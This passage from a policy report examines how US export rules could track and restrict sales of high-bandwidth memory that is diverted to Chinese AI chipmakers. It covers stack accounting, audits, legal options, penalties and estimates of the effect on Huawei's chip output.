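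A percentage also works badly for small orders. If a start-up buys 60 stacks for its first chips and loses one, the gap is 1.7%. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) raised a similar problem with the foundry rule. It asked BIS to exempt prototype wafers, arguing that batches of a few hundred dies are too small to support AI applications. Exempting small memory orders would be riskier, because a smuggler could place many of them. BIS could instead ask for an explanation of every missing stack but freeze shipments only when the number missing passes a set minimum, such as five.

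The current wording is also unclear about gaps of less than 1%. One paragraph requires the seller to confirm that the two numbers match, while another counts a gap as a red flag only if it exceeds 1%. On a strict reading, a seller missing even one stack does not meet the exception's conditions, so a careful seller would document every loss.

Raising the limit to 5% would stop most false alarms, but it would also let a thief take up to 500 stacks from an order of 10,000 if the packaging house lost no others. At the reported Chinese price of $4,000 for an HBM3E stack, those would be worth $2 million. A better rule would keep the limit low and apply it only to missing stacks that nobody can account for.

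### Proof that scrap was destroyed

A fuller count would subtract every legitimate place a stack could be:

unexplained stacks = shipped − in finished chips − destroyed − returned unused − still in stock

Unlike the honest packaging house in the example, a dishonest one might build 2,440 packages, lose only 20 of them and sell 200 loose stacks. It would then tell the memory maker that 70 packages had failed.

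| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks in finished chips | 9,680 | 9,680 |
| Returned unused | 40 | 40 |
| Destroyed, with proof | 280 | 80 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 200 |
| Gap under the present rule | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Unexplained share | 0% | 2% |

The present count raises a red flag in both cases, but the regulation doesn't specify what evidence would resolve it, so a seller might accept a letter blaming a bad production run. If the stacks were HBM3E, the dishonest packaging house could sell them in China for $800,000.

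A useful record of a destroyed package would identify the package and each stack in it, the test it failed, the date, who destroyed it, and who witnessed the destruction. The packaging house would also have to crush or shred the memory, because when a package fails due to a faulty processor, all four stacks beside it may still work, and workshops in Shenzhen already know how to remove them. A scrap dealer's receipt would therefore be weak evidence that the memory had been destroyed.

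Engineers need to keep some failed packages to find out what went wrong. The packaging house could list those as stock until it destroys them. The stock count would also reveal surplus memory from a cancelled project, but only if someone checks that the stacks are on the shelf. BIS could also set a time limit, such as six months, after which the owner has to explain why it still holds unused memory.

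### Newer memory and buyers outside China

The simplest extension would be to raise the 3.3 limit so that the exception covers HBM3E, but this alone would help smugglers. The exception mostly requires the finished chip to fall below the performance thresholds, and a deliberately useless processor would easily meet that condition. A front company could buy the memory directly, ship it straight to a packaging site and account for every stack. The condition does little harm while the exception covers only slow, old memory, but for newer memory BIS would also have to ask whether the processor had any real use for that memory.

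Raising the limit would not affect sales to Taiwan or South Korea either, because a seller needs an exception only where it would otherwise need a licence. A duty to count memory there would require a new rule. That rule would have to leave out the performance limit, since genuine AI chips exceed it, and probably the return of finished chips as well. SK hynix would gain little from having TSMC send every Nvidia processor through South Korea to be counted, since the packaging house could do the counting on site.

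No single company has all the necessary records. The memory maker knows which stacks it shipped, and the packaging house knows what happened to them. On transistor counts, the Semiconductor Industry Association argues that only the firm that does the packaging, not one that provides only test services, can verify the contents of a package. The same should usually be true of memory. The association also says that a packaging house cannot accurately vouch for a finished chip before receiving and examining it. A statement made when the designer orders the memory can therefore only describe a plan, so the seller needs a second statement after the chips are finished.

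The packaging site itself should make that statement. The association wants BIS to let parent companies vouch for their subsidiaries under the foundry rule. That may be reasonable for a design's transistor count, but a head office is less likely to know whether 200 stacks have left a warehouse in another country.

Someone also has to combine the records of different memory makers. Suppose a designer buys 10,000 stacks each from Samsung and SK hynix but makes only 2,500 four-stack chips. With help from a dishonest packaging house, it could report the same chips to both suppliers. Each supplier's count would balance even though 10,000 stacks were missing. BIS or an independent auditor could catch this by comparing the reports, but neither memory maker could alone.

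BIS's existing shipping data would not fill the gap. In December 2024, BIS instructed exporters to enter the code C71 in the American export filing system when they use License Exception HBM. But that system records only exports from the United States, so it would not include a shipment from a Korean memory plant to a Taiwanese packaging plant.

### Serial numbers and audits

Section 740.25 requires only a count of units, but recording serial numbers would prevent double counting. The JEDEC standard for HBM already gives each stack an electronic identity record that includes its maker and serial number, and test equipment can read it. The memory maker could log the serial number at shipment, and the packaging house could read it on arrival and again in the finished package. The final reading would also expose any non-working dummy used in place of a real stack.

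An electronic number is harder to fake than a label. In the Super Micro case, the alleged smugglers put serial-number stickers on replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether equipment works, in addition to checking its labels. For memory, the auditor should choose which finished chips to test and read the numbers directly from the stacks.

Avellar and Grunewald assess three methods of tracing finished AI chips that could be adapted to memory. In the first, an auditor follows a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse logs. They rate this method "low" for effectiveness because companies can forge documents. They rate site visits "high", though these take a lot of staff time. They also give a "high" rating to a newer idea, in which the owner must send back randomly chosen chips at short notice.

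A memory auditor could combine these methods by picking serial numbers from the memory maker's shipping log and asking the packaging house to produce each stack. The stack might be loose, in a finished chip, or in a crushed package with a record of its destruction. The chance of picking at least one missing stack is approximately:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(sample size)

If 2% of the stacks are missing, as in the dishonest example, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one missing stack, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. An auditor would not need to inspect all 10,000. The check works best before the finished chips leave, because afterwards the auditor has to ask the designer or its customers to present them for inspection.

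The packaging house would need to keep better stock records than the EAR now requires. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general recordkeeping rules do not include inventory logs. BIS previously required such logs, along with twice-yearly reports, from data centres in a trusted-buyer programme, but according to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule removed that programme.

### What packaging houses would have to reveal

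Counting memory stacks does not require seeing the processor's design, so it avoids the confidentiality problem that the Bureau of Industry and Security found with foundries. The number of stacks in a package is also much easier to establish than the number of transistors.

The count would still reveal commercial secrets. A supplier that knew how many good chips came from each shipment could work out the customer's production and the packaging company's failure rate. This is a particular problem with Samsung, which makes HBM but also competes with TSMC in making and packaging chips. TSMC would not want to send Samsung quarterly figures on its packaging failures.

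The packaging house could instead send the full record to BIS or an auditor bound to secrecy, and the memory maker could learn only the number of unexplained stacks. If that number were too high, the memory maker would stop shipping without needing to know why. Contracts between packaging houses and their customers would have to allow the disclosure. If auditors held the records, BIS would first have to set up the accreditation system it still lacks.

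### When every stack is accounted for

A perfect count does not show where the finished chips go. In the smuggling scheme reported in November 2026, the packaging houses put the memory where the front company asks. The packages then go to Hong Kong declared as processors, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots, according to TechRadar. If the front company orders 10,000 stacks, all 10,000 could leave the packaging house in finished packages. The same could be true of the packages that Faraday allegedly shipped.

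After that point, the memory maker's legal responsibility is limited. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a chip seller is not liable for what happens after a distributor resells its products unless the seller knew the distributor intended to divert them. The reseller remains liable under the EAR even if it is foreign, but BIS may need another government's help to see the reseller's records.

Serial numbers could still help investigators after a diversion, because a teardown like TechInsights' does not otherwise show who first bought the memory. If a laboratory can read a recovered stack's serial number, the memory maker can look up which designer and packaging house received it. The number may be hard to read once the stack is attached to a new processor, and a stack salvaged from an old Nvidia card would lead investigators to an innocent buyer. But if several recovered stacks came from one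 small designer's recent orders, the memory maker would have good reason to stop supplying that designer.

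## Legal forms the requirement could take, and who would enforce it

BIS could require memory makers to vet their buyers without a new law, perhaps within days. It already claims jurisdiction over HBM made in South Korea, and it has tried most of the possible legal forms in its rules on processors. BIS would find it harder to check compliance, because its staff is small, and to keep the rule in force while the United States negotiates with China.

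Few people have published specific proposals on HBM sales. The most complete set, from AI Frontiers in February 2026, includes red-flag warnings, investigations of Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers, and rewards for whistleblowers. These would help BIS enforce the current rules, but a memory maker could still sell to a firm it knew little about. Most of the stricter options have precedents in the rules on processors, so the support and opposition listed in the table often concern those rules. The times in the table are rough estimates.

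| Option | Whom it binds | What would count as a breach | Time to adopt | Support and opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-flag guidance | Anyone selling or packaging HBM | Ignoring a warning sign when the sale needs a licence | Days | AI Frontiers supports it |
| Letters from BIS | The companies that receive one | Making a sale the letter forbids | Days | No known campaign for HBM; Washington gave TSMC a similar order |
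| Presumption with an approved-buyer list | Memory makers and distributors | Selling to an unlisted buyer without rebutting the presumption | Months, mainly for vetting | BIS uses one for foundries; the Semiconductor Industry Association sought exemptions |
| Worldwide licence with exceptions | Every seller and reseller | Any sale without a licence or an exception | Months | The Trump administration dropped a broad version for AI chips |
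| Control of packages by their memory | Anyone shipping them to China | Exporting a package above a memory limit | Weeks | No known sponsor |
| Act of Congress | Whomever the act names | Whatever the act forbids | Months or years | Many lawmakers back related bills on AI chips |

### How American law reaches Samsung and SK hynix

A stack of high-bandwidth memory can go from a South Korean factory to a Taiwanese packaging plant without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule can still cover it, even if it contains no American parts, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains.

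BIS can have jurisdiction over the stack without requiring a licence for every sale. Many direct product rules apply only to goods bound for particular countries or companies. The one for advanced computing applies worldwide, and BIS kept it when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The National Law Review describes this worldwide rule as covering foreign-made chips in entry 3A090, but doesn't specify which paragraphs. If the rule includes 3A090.c, which covers HBM, an SK hynix stack sold to a Taiwanese designer is already under American jurisdiction and needs no licence only because BIS has chosen not to require one. BIS could change that by amending its licence requirements. If the rule leaves out HBM, BIS would also have to extend it, but could make both changes in one document.

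Washington also has practical leverage over both companies. SK hynix makes 40% of its DRAM at Wuxi in China and Samsung makes 40% of its NAND flash storage at Xi'an, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*. The plants rely heavily on etching tools from American suppliers. Until 2025 the companies had standing permission to import some controlled tools, but they now must renew their licences every year. Neither would readily defy BIS to keep a few small HBM customers. Carrying out a threat to withhold the tools would be damaging, though, because it would reduce the supply of ordinary memory during a shortage.

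When South Korea's trade ministry accepted the American claim in December 2024, it said companies could limit the damage by switching to forms of export that the American rules allowed, KBS World reported. It also arranged a meeting with chip companies, offered them advice on compliance and promised to raise their difficulties with Washington. Seoul might react differently to controls on sales to its allies or its own companies.

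### Guidance and letters

BIS can issue guidance quickly because it doesn't have to change any regulation. In May 2025 it published three guidance documents on AI chips with its announcement about the AI Diffusion Rule, as Mondaq reported. In a similar document for HBM, BIS could describe the smuggling method and tell sellers to question orders that pair fast memory with a weak processor.

This would not create a new licence requirement, but once BIS had publicly described the method, a distributor that received such an order would struggle to argue that it had seen nothing unusual. The test would still be whether the seller knew, in the broad legal sense, of a forbidden user or destination, so a front company with no visible link to China could get memory by giving a plausible answer.

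BIS wrote a stronger duty into its November 2026 rule on data centres. A chip seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether Chinese parties own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

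That duty doesn't apply to loose HBM, but it would suit sales through distributors such as CoAsia. If CoAsia refused to name the final customer, the refusal would then count against Samsung. BIS would need to put this presumption into a regulation, because guidance cannot change the legal test for knowledge.

Several of BIS's controls also let it "inform" an individual company in writing that certain sales need a licence because the risk of diversion is too high. The company must comply once it receives the notice, even if BIS has not issued a public rule. After the Sophgo case, the United States ordered TSMC to stop exporting AI chips to China, according to SBS.

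Letters would work unusually well for HBM because three companies make 97% of it, according to AI Frontiers. BIS could send all three the same letter, requiring a licence for any sale of HBM3 or newer memory to a buyer not on an attached list. A few more letters could cover the distributors.

A letter binds only its recipient, so a chip designer that bought stacks legitimately could still resell them to a firm that had received no letter. Letters also need not be public, so a start-up refused memory might never learn why or have a chance to object. And an administration that wanted to relax the restriction during trade talks could withdraw the letter with little public debate.

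### A presumption or a worldwide licence

BIS could put the burden of proof on the seller by presuming that every sale of loose HBM is for a Chinese company unless the buyer is on an approved list or the seller has evidence to the contrary. To prove a violation, BIS would have to show only that a memory maker shipped to an unlisted buyer without such evidence, not that it knew where the memory was going.

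Compiling the list of approved buyers would be slow, because BIS could add the four largest buyers at once but would have to vet the smaller designers one by one. Under the foundry rule, small designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. Applicants can then count as authorised for another 180 days, until about the end of June 2027. Designers are still in the transitional period almost two years after BIS issued that rule.

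A worldwide licence requirement would go further, covering every sale of loose HBM that did not qualify for an exception. BIS could write exceptions for approved designers, shipments to the packaging houses they use, and small samples. Regular buyers might notice little difference between this and a presumption.

A duty on memory makers would not cover sales by other companies, such as a Taiwanese designer that cancelled a chip and sold its leftover memory to another Taiwanese company. A worldwide requirement could cover such sales, because the EAR also regulate reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It is the only option here, short of an act of Congress, that would directly control surplus memory before anyone tried to send it to China.

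The Trump administration seems unlikely to adopt a broad requirement, because it dropped the worldwide controls on AI chips that it inherited. But its November 2026 rule requires a licence worldwide for certain chips from designers without approved or authorised status. An HBM rule that covered only unvetted buyers would fit the administration's policy better than one that covered every buyer.

### Conditions BIS set for H200 sales

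The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 is the closest recent precedent for making a seller certify facts about its buyer. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must show that supplying China will not take production capacity away from customers in the United States. It must also confirm that no prohibited user will receive the chips and that the recipient rigorously checks its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

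Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the recipient in China, which may be a distributor, must in turn vet its own customers. For HBM, the equivalent would be a signed statement from the chip designer about its product and customers, supported by the designer's own checks on those customers.

The testing requirement would need more adaptation. Loose stacks often go directly from South Korea to Taiwan, so a laboratory in the United States would not receive them. Testing the memory alone would not help either, because smuggled stacks are genuine. The laboratory would have to test the finished package to check whether its processor worked and needed so much bandwidth.

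BIS also has more leverage over H200 exporters than over memory makers. H200 exporters need a licence to sell to China, and BIS can attach conditions to it. A memory maker currently needs no licence to sell to an independent Taiwanese company, so BIS would first have to create a licence requirement from which it could exempt compliant sellers.

There is little practical experience with the H200 rule. Nvidia said on its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling the licensed chips (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). It is still unclear how well the customer checks would stop a determined buyer.

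### Controlling a package by its memory

BIS could control the packages that smugglers send to China instead of sales of loose HBM. A package with a weak processor may fall outside entry 3A090 if processing is its "dominant function". Removing that exclusion would often fail to bring such packages under control because of the way BIS measures memory.

The threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre applies to the area of the whole package. Suppose a smuggler puts two HBM3E stacks, with a combined bandwidth of 2,000 GB/s, into a package 40 millimetres square:

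bandwidth density = 2,000 ÷ (40 × 40) = 1.25 GB/s per mm²

The package would be below the threshold even without the exclusion. BIS would have to count the area of the stacks alone or limit their total bandwidth. It used total bandwidth in the H200 rule, but a limit meant to stop smuggling would need to be far below that rule's 6,500 GB/s. A single HBM2E stack provides only about 460 GB/s.

A low limit on its own would also cover ordinary AI chips, which BIS already regulates by processing performance. BIS could therefore require a licence only when the package had both HBM and an unusually high ratio of memory bandwidth to processing performance. Some scientific processors and programmable chips would meet both conditions, but their makers would need a licence only for shipments to China and the other restricted destinations, not for sales to Europe or Japan.

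A smuggler would not apply for the licence, so the change would matter more to the packaging house and the freight company, which can currently say that they are handling a low-performance processor. It would also give customs officers a clear reason to stop a package bound for Hong Kong. But it would not stop loose stacks from being smuggled into China, so it would work best alongside checks on the original buyer.

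### Bills in Congress

An act of Congress would usually take longer to adopt than a BIS rule, but it would be harder to bargain away, because the bureau can suspend a rule by publishing a notice. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include three bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's sources. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

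- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

As reported, none of the three would make memory makers vet their buyers, though the Chip Security Act comes closest. A loose stack cannot report its own location, but a memory maker could monitor its inventory by serial number. Whether the act would cover loose stacks depends on how the final text defines an AI chip.

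As introduced in April, the MATCH Act gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before the United States acted alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Congress could give South Korea and Taiwan a similar period to write their own rules on HBM buyers. But a public deadline would also give Chinese companies time to stockpile, which is why AI Frontiers puts speed ahead of full agreement with allies.

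Tighter controls have broad support in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, with its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, and senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, in favour. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it and endorsed a post arguing that it would limit President Trump's freedom to deal with China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A law on HBM buyers might meet the same objection.

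Late changes to legislation are also possible. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got the GAIN AI Act removed from the defence bill. The proposal would have given American companies first claim on AI chips.

### What South Korean and Taiwanese law adds

South Korea and Taiwan can search a warehouse on their own territory, question its staff and stop a shipment at the port. BIS generally needs their cooperation to do any of this there. Both also have their own export controls, which they could use against smugglers without relying on American jurisdiction.

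South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence for "strategic items", a list based largely on agreements among groups of countries. One of these groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and decides by consensus, so South Korea could not count on it to add HBM quickly. Tom's Hardware implies that loose HBM already falls under both American and South Korean controls, but the South Korean part is less certain because the trade ministry's reported comments in December 2024 concerned the American rule.

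South Korean customs officers had uncovered about $560 million in trade violations by May 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай*. About a third of that, $187 million, involved strategic goods, including chips that companies had exported without permission or under false declarations. The figures don't show how much of this was HBM, or how much the officers missed.

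Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods and keeps a list of foreign organisations that need special scrutiny. It added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to the list in June 2025. A Taiwanese company that knowingly shipped memory to Huawei without a permit would risk prosecution in Taiwan. The listing would be less useful if the company shipped to an unknown trader in Hong Kong.

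Export laws also have a gap when the buyer and seller are in the same country. If Samsung sells memory to a South Korean design firm, South Korea's export controls normally don't apply until someone ships the memory or the finished package abroad. American rules can cover that first sale, but South Korea would probably need a new rule on domestic sales to impose the same duty.

### Money, penalties and prosecutions

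BIS has a small budget for a bureau that oversees exports worldwide. AI Frontiers described its enforcement as severely short of resources and urged Congress to grant a request for $303 million, 60% more than its budget at the time, which implies a budget of about $189 million. BIS had roughly 500 to 600 employees in 2024, and HBM was only one of the many products they had to cover.

An HBM rule would be easier to supervise than most, because BIS could get its sales data from three companies and already knows the largest buyers. Unfamiliar firms would take the most work, because officials would have to examine their owners and products, then visit some of them abroad, often with another government's permission. A rule that only required sellers to keep better records would save BIS work at first, but it would deter few sellers if officials never read the records.

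The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows prison terms of up to 20 years and criminal fines of up to $1 million for each wilful violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction or roughly $370,000, whichever is greater. For an illegal sale of 100,000 HBM3E stacks at $432 each, the maximum civil penalty would be $86.4 million. A large memory maker could afford that, but it would have much more to lose if BIS restricted its access to American technology.

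The penalty against Seagate is a useful precedent because it also involved a product made abroad. In April 2023 BIS fined the American disk-drive maker $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without licences. After its two main competitors stopped supplying Huawei, Seagate took the business. A memory maker with unsold HBM could face the same temptation. The fine was about 27% of the value of the sales, well below the legal maximum.

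BIS can usually impose a civil penalty without proving intent. That helps less with HBM sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, where the licence requirement depends on "knowledge", so investigators must find evidence of what the seller knew or deliberately avoided learning. A presumption or a worldwide licence requirement would remove much of that difficulty.

American authorities have recently prosecuted individuals, but the best-known cases concern AI chips and servers. Tom's Hardware mentions the arrests of people linked to Super Micro and of the chief executive of a Californian technology company, and says that Taiwan and Malaysia have stepped up their own efforts. No one appears to have been publicly prosecuted over the HBM schemes that SemiAnalysis and The Information described.

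BIS may be able to investigate those schemes without a new rule, because it declared in November 2026 that its controls had always covered indirect purchases for Chinese companies. It also advised companies to voluntarily disclose violations, according to Holland & Knight. If a Taiwanese or South Korean company had knowingly bought HBM for a Chinese client, BIS could try to penalise it for past sales. The company might reply that BIS had not made its interpretation of the controls clear at the time, but that defence would probably be weaker for a disguised purchase than for the data-centre rentals that prompted the declaration.

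Whistleblowers could supply the missing evidence of what people knew. An engineer at a front company would know that its processor had no customers, and a packaging worker might know that it did not work. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information helped BIS collect. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill would also bar employers from retaliating.

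A fine like the $36 million that Bosch agreed to pay would yield an award of $3.6 million to $10.8 million. The offer would appeal less to an employee of a small front company, which could move its money to Hong Kong and never pay the fine. Rewards should therefore work better against established distributors and packaging houses. The House does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

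### Bargaining with China

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted the United States to relax its controls on HBM as part of a trade deal. The United States has kept entry 3A090.c, so China did not get a general relaxation, but the January 2026 decision on H200s offered Chinese companies a legal way to buy advanced HBM inside finished processors.

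A different export control, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, became part of the trade truce. It extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm in which they held a combined stake of 50% or more. The United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and in return China suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

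For HBM, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters most when a buyer has several owners. Suppose two blacklisted Chinese companies hold 30% and 25% of a chip designer in Singapore. Under the Affiliates Rule, their combined 55% would subject the designer to the same restrictions as its owners. The HBM rule depends on whether the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and a company without a majority owner may not have an ultimate parent. A cautious seller should still investigate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) argues that sellers must still resolve doubts about the size of a blacklisted company's stake during the suspension.

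Diplomacy may also have protected China's own memory industry. In May 2025, BIS was reportedly considering adding CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, to the Entity List. AI Frontiers says the plan seemed to have been shelved because of the trade talks.

The truce did not stop BIS from issuing its November 2026 rule on data centres, foundries and diversion through other countries. A rule about HBM buyers in Taiwan and South Korea would resemble that rule more than a new ban on direct sales to China, which BIS already restricts. Beijing could still object, particularly if the rule cut off memory that Chinese chipmakers had come to depend on, and it could threaten to limit rare-earth exports again. BIS could respond by suspending guidance, letters or a regulation, but if Congress had written the duty into law, the administration could waive it only if that law allowed it.

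## How far stricter sales rules would reduce Chinese AI chip output

The best public estimate, from a model by Epoch AI, is that ending all HBM smuggling in 2026 would have cut the computing power of the AI chips Huawei made that year by less than 5%. The estimate covers only Huawei, which Epoch thinks accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces. The effect of ending smuggling could grow as Huawei runs out of the foreign memory that Chinese firms bought before the controls, or shrink as Chinese memory makers expand.

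### How Epoch AI counts Huawei's chips

Epoch assumes that Huawei has more processors than HBM to go with them. It therefore estimates how much memory Huawei gets from each source and converts that into chips:

chips = memory reaching Huawei (GB) × share that survives packaging ÷ memory per chip (GB)

Epoch estimates the stockpile from 13 million stacks of 16 GB each, or 208 million GB, and assumes that Huawei got 80% of it, about 166 million GB. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. If 80% of packages worked, making them used about 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs in 2026.

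To add up different chips, Epoch divides each one's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022. The Ascend 950DT and 950PR each count as about half an H100. Epoch's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents implies that the older 910C, which has larger processor dies, counts as about 0.79 of an H100. The last two columns below follow from Epoch's chip counts and each chip's specifications.

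| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, not HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 43% | 31% |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | 910C | 280,000 | 221,000 | 25% | 23% |
| HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 150,000 | 118,000 | 13% | 12% |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | 14% | 25% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% | 8% |

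The largest number in the table is a production target, not an output of the memory model. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported the target in May 2026. Epoch notes that its total of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. This is a weak check because the target and the expected shipments both reflect Huawei's own plans.

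### What ending the smuggling would remove

Without the HBM smuggled in 2026, Huawei would make 80,000 fewer chips. This would cut its output of 880,000 H100-equivalents by about 40,000, or 4.6%. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents that year, so Huawei's output would fall from 3.8% of Nvidia's to 3.7%.

The loss is larger in memory bandwidth, at 8%, because the smuggled stacks go into Huawei's fastest chip. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The smuggled memory would be enough for half of those chips.

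Memory smuggled in 2025 made a bigger difference. Epoch assumes that Huawei used it in 910Cs that year, leaving enough stockpiled memory for another 150,000 in 2026. Including these, 230,000 chips in 2026 depend on smuggling, equivalent to about 158,000 H100s, or 18% of that year's computing power. A perfect rule in force since the start of 2025 might have prevented this, but a rule adopted now cannot recover memory that was already smuggled.

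No realistic rule would stop the whole flow of high-bandwidth memory, because salvage and leaks would continue. A rule that halved the flow would reduce Huawei's computing power by about 2.3%.

Even the 4.6% could overstate the loss of processing power. Because the 950DT and 950PR share a processor, Huawei could package the 80,000 processors with slower memory, if it could get enough, and sell them as 950PRs. Its output in H100-equivalents would then stay the same, but each chip would have 60% less bandwidth than a 950DT and be much worse at some work.

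### The weak evidence on smuggled memory

Epoch estimated the amount of smuggled HBM from the monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, the two Taiwanese companies in the 2025 allegations, without observing any smuggled stacks. It treated revenue above a normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, divided that revenue by an assumed price of $15 per GB, and assigned 80% of the memory to Huawei. Epoch calls the result highly speculative and says readers should treat it as a scenario.

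The chip estimates depend heavily on the revenue figures. If packaging losses are the same as for the 910C, the 80,000 chips for 2026 correspond to 12 million GB of memory and $180 million of unexplained revenue. The 150,000 chips for 2025 correspond to about $450 million. If the two firms charged $30 per GB instead of $15, both chip counts would halve.

There are several reasons to think the estimate is too high:

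- Memory prices have soared in 2026, so a distributor's revenue could jump without any increase in the quantity it sells.
- CoAsia allegedly sold its HBM to Faraday. If Epoch added the two firms' extra revenue together, it may have counted the same stacks twice.
- Patel and colleagues thought that the companies' revenues had returned to normal by September 2025, which makes a large flow through them in 2026 less likely.

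But the method would miss any smuggler other than these two firms, such as the front company that The Information described in November 2026, which publishes no monthly revenue. In June, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reported that some Chinese companies were still getting foreign HBM3 through overseas offices and partners in third countries. If the true flow in 2026 were three times Epoch's figure, it would account for 120,000 H100-equivalents, or about 12.5% of a slightly larger total.

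The count could therefore be too high or too low, but an undercount is probably the more serious error, because two companies that the press has already named are unlikely to be the main route two years later.

### How much HBM China can make

By Epoch's figures, Chinese-made HBM already goes into three times as many Huawei chips as the HBM smuggled in 2026. Nearly all of it comes from the DRAM maker CXMT. Epoch takes its capacity figures from SemiAnalysis, where Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

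Epoch adds a tenth as much for XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, and assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM and 75% of CXMT's. This may overestimate XMC's output. Its HBM line has been under construction since early 2024 and nobody has confirmed any output, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). If XMC made no HBM, Huawei would have about 28,000 fewer chips.

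Forecasts of China's HBM production in 2026 differ widely. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. In February 2026, AI Frontiers forecast 7 million "dies", which it said would supply about 600,000 chips with eight stacks each if 70% of the packaged chips worked. That arithmetic only fits stacks:

7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500 chips

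AI Frontiers almost certainly meant 7 million stacks rather than 7 million dies. With eight dies in each stack, 7 million dies would make only 875,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 working chips.

Epoch's figure is much lower, at about 1.2 million stacks against 4.9 million in working chips on AI Frontiers' assumptions. Huawei's documentation shows four stacks in a 950DT, so 240,000 of them contain 960,000 stacks, and the share that goes to other Chinese chip designers makes up the rest. Timing may explain the gap. Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches the 30,000 wafers a month only in December, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Those two adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them, Epoch and AI Frontiers would roughly agree.

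Epoch's adjustments seem right, given how recently CXMT's production began. In late August 2026, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing it. By late October, CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Only 20–30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix.

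Raising that yield from 25% to 33% would let Chinese HBM supply 320,000 of Huawei's chips instead of 240,000 from the same wafers. The increase would replace all the memory smuggled in 2026. CXMT may find this hard. Wang and colleagues describe cracked dies, warping and poor bonds as it stacks more layers, and say that even the leading makers have trouble with 12-layer stacks. CXMT also earns more from ordinary memory and gets over three times as many bits of it from each wafer.

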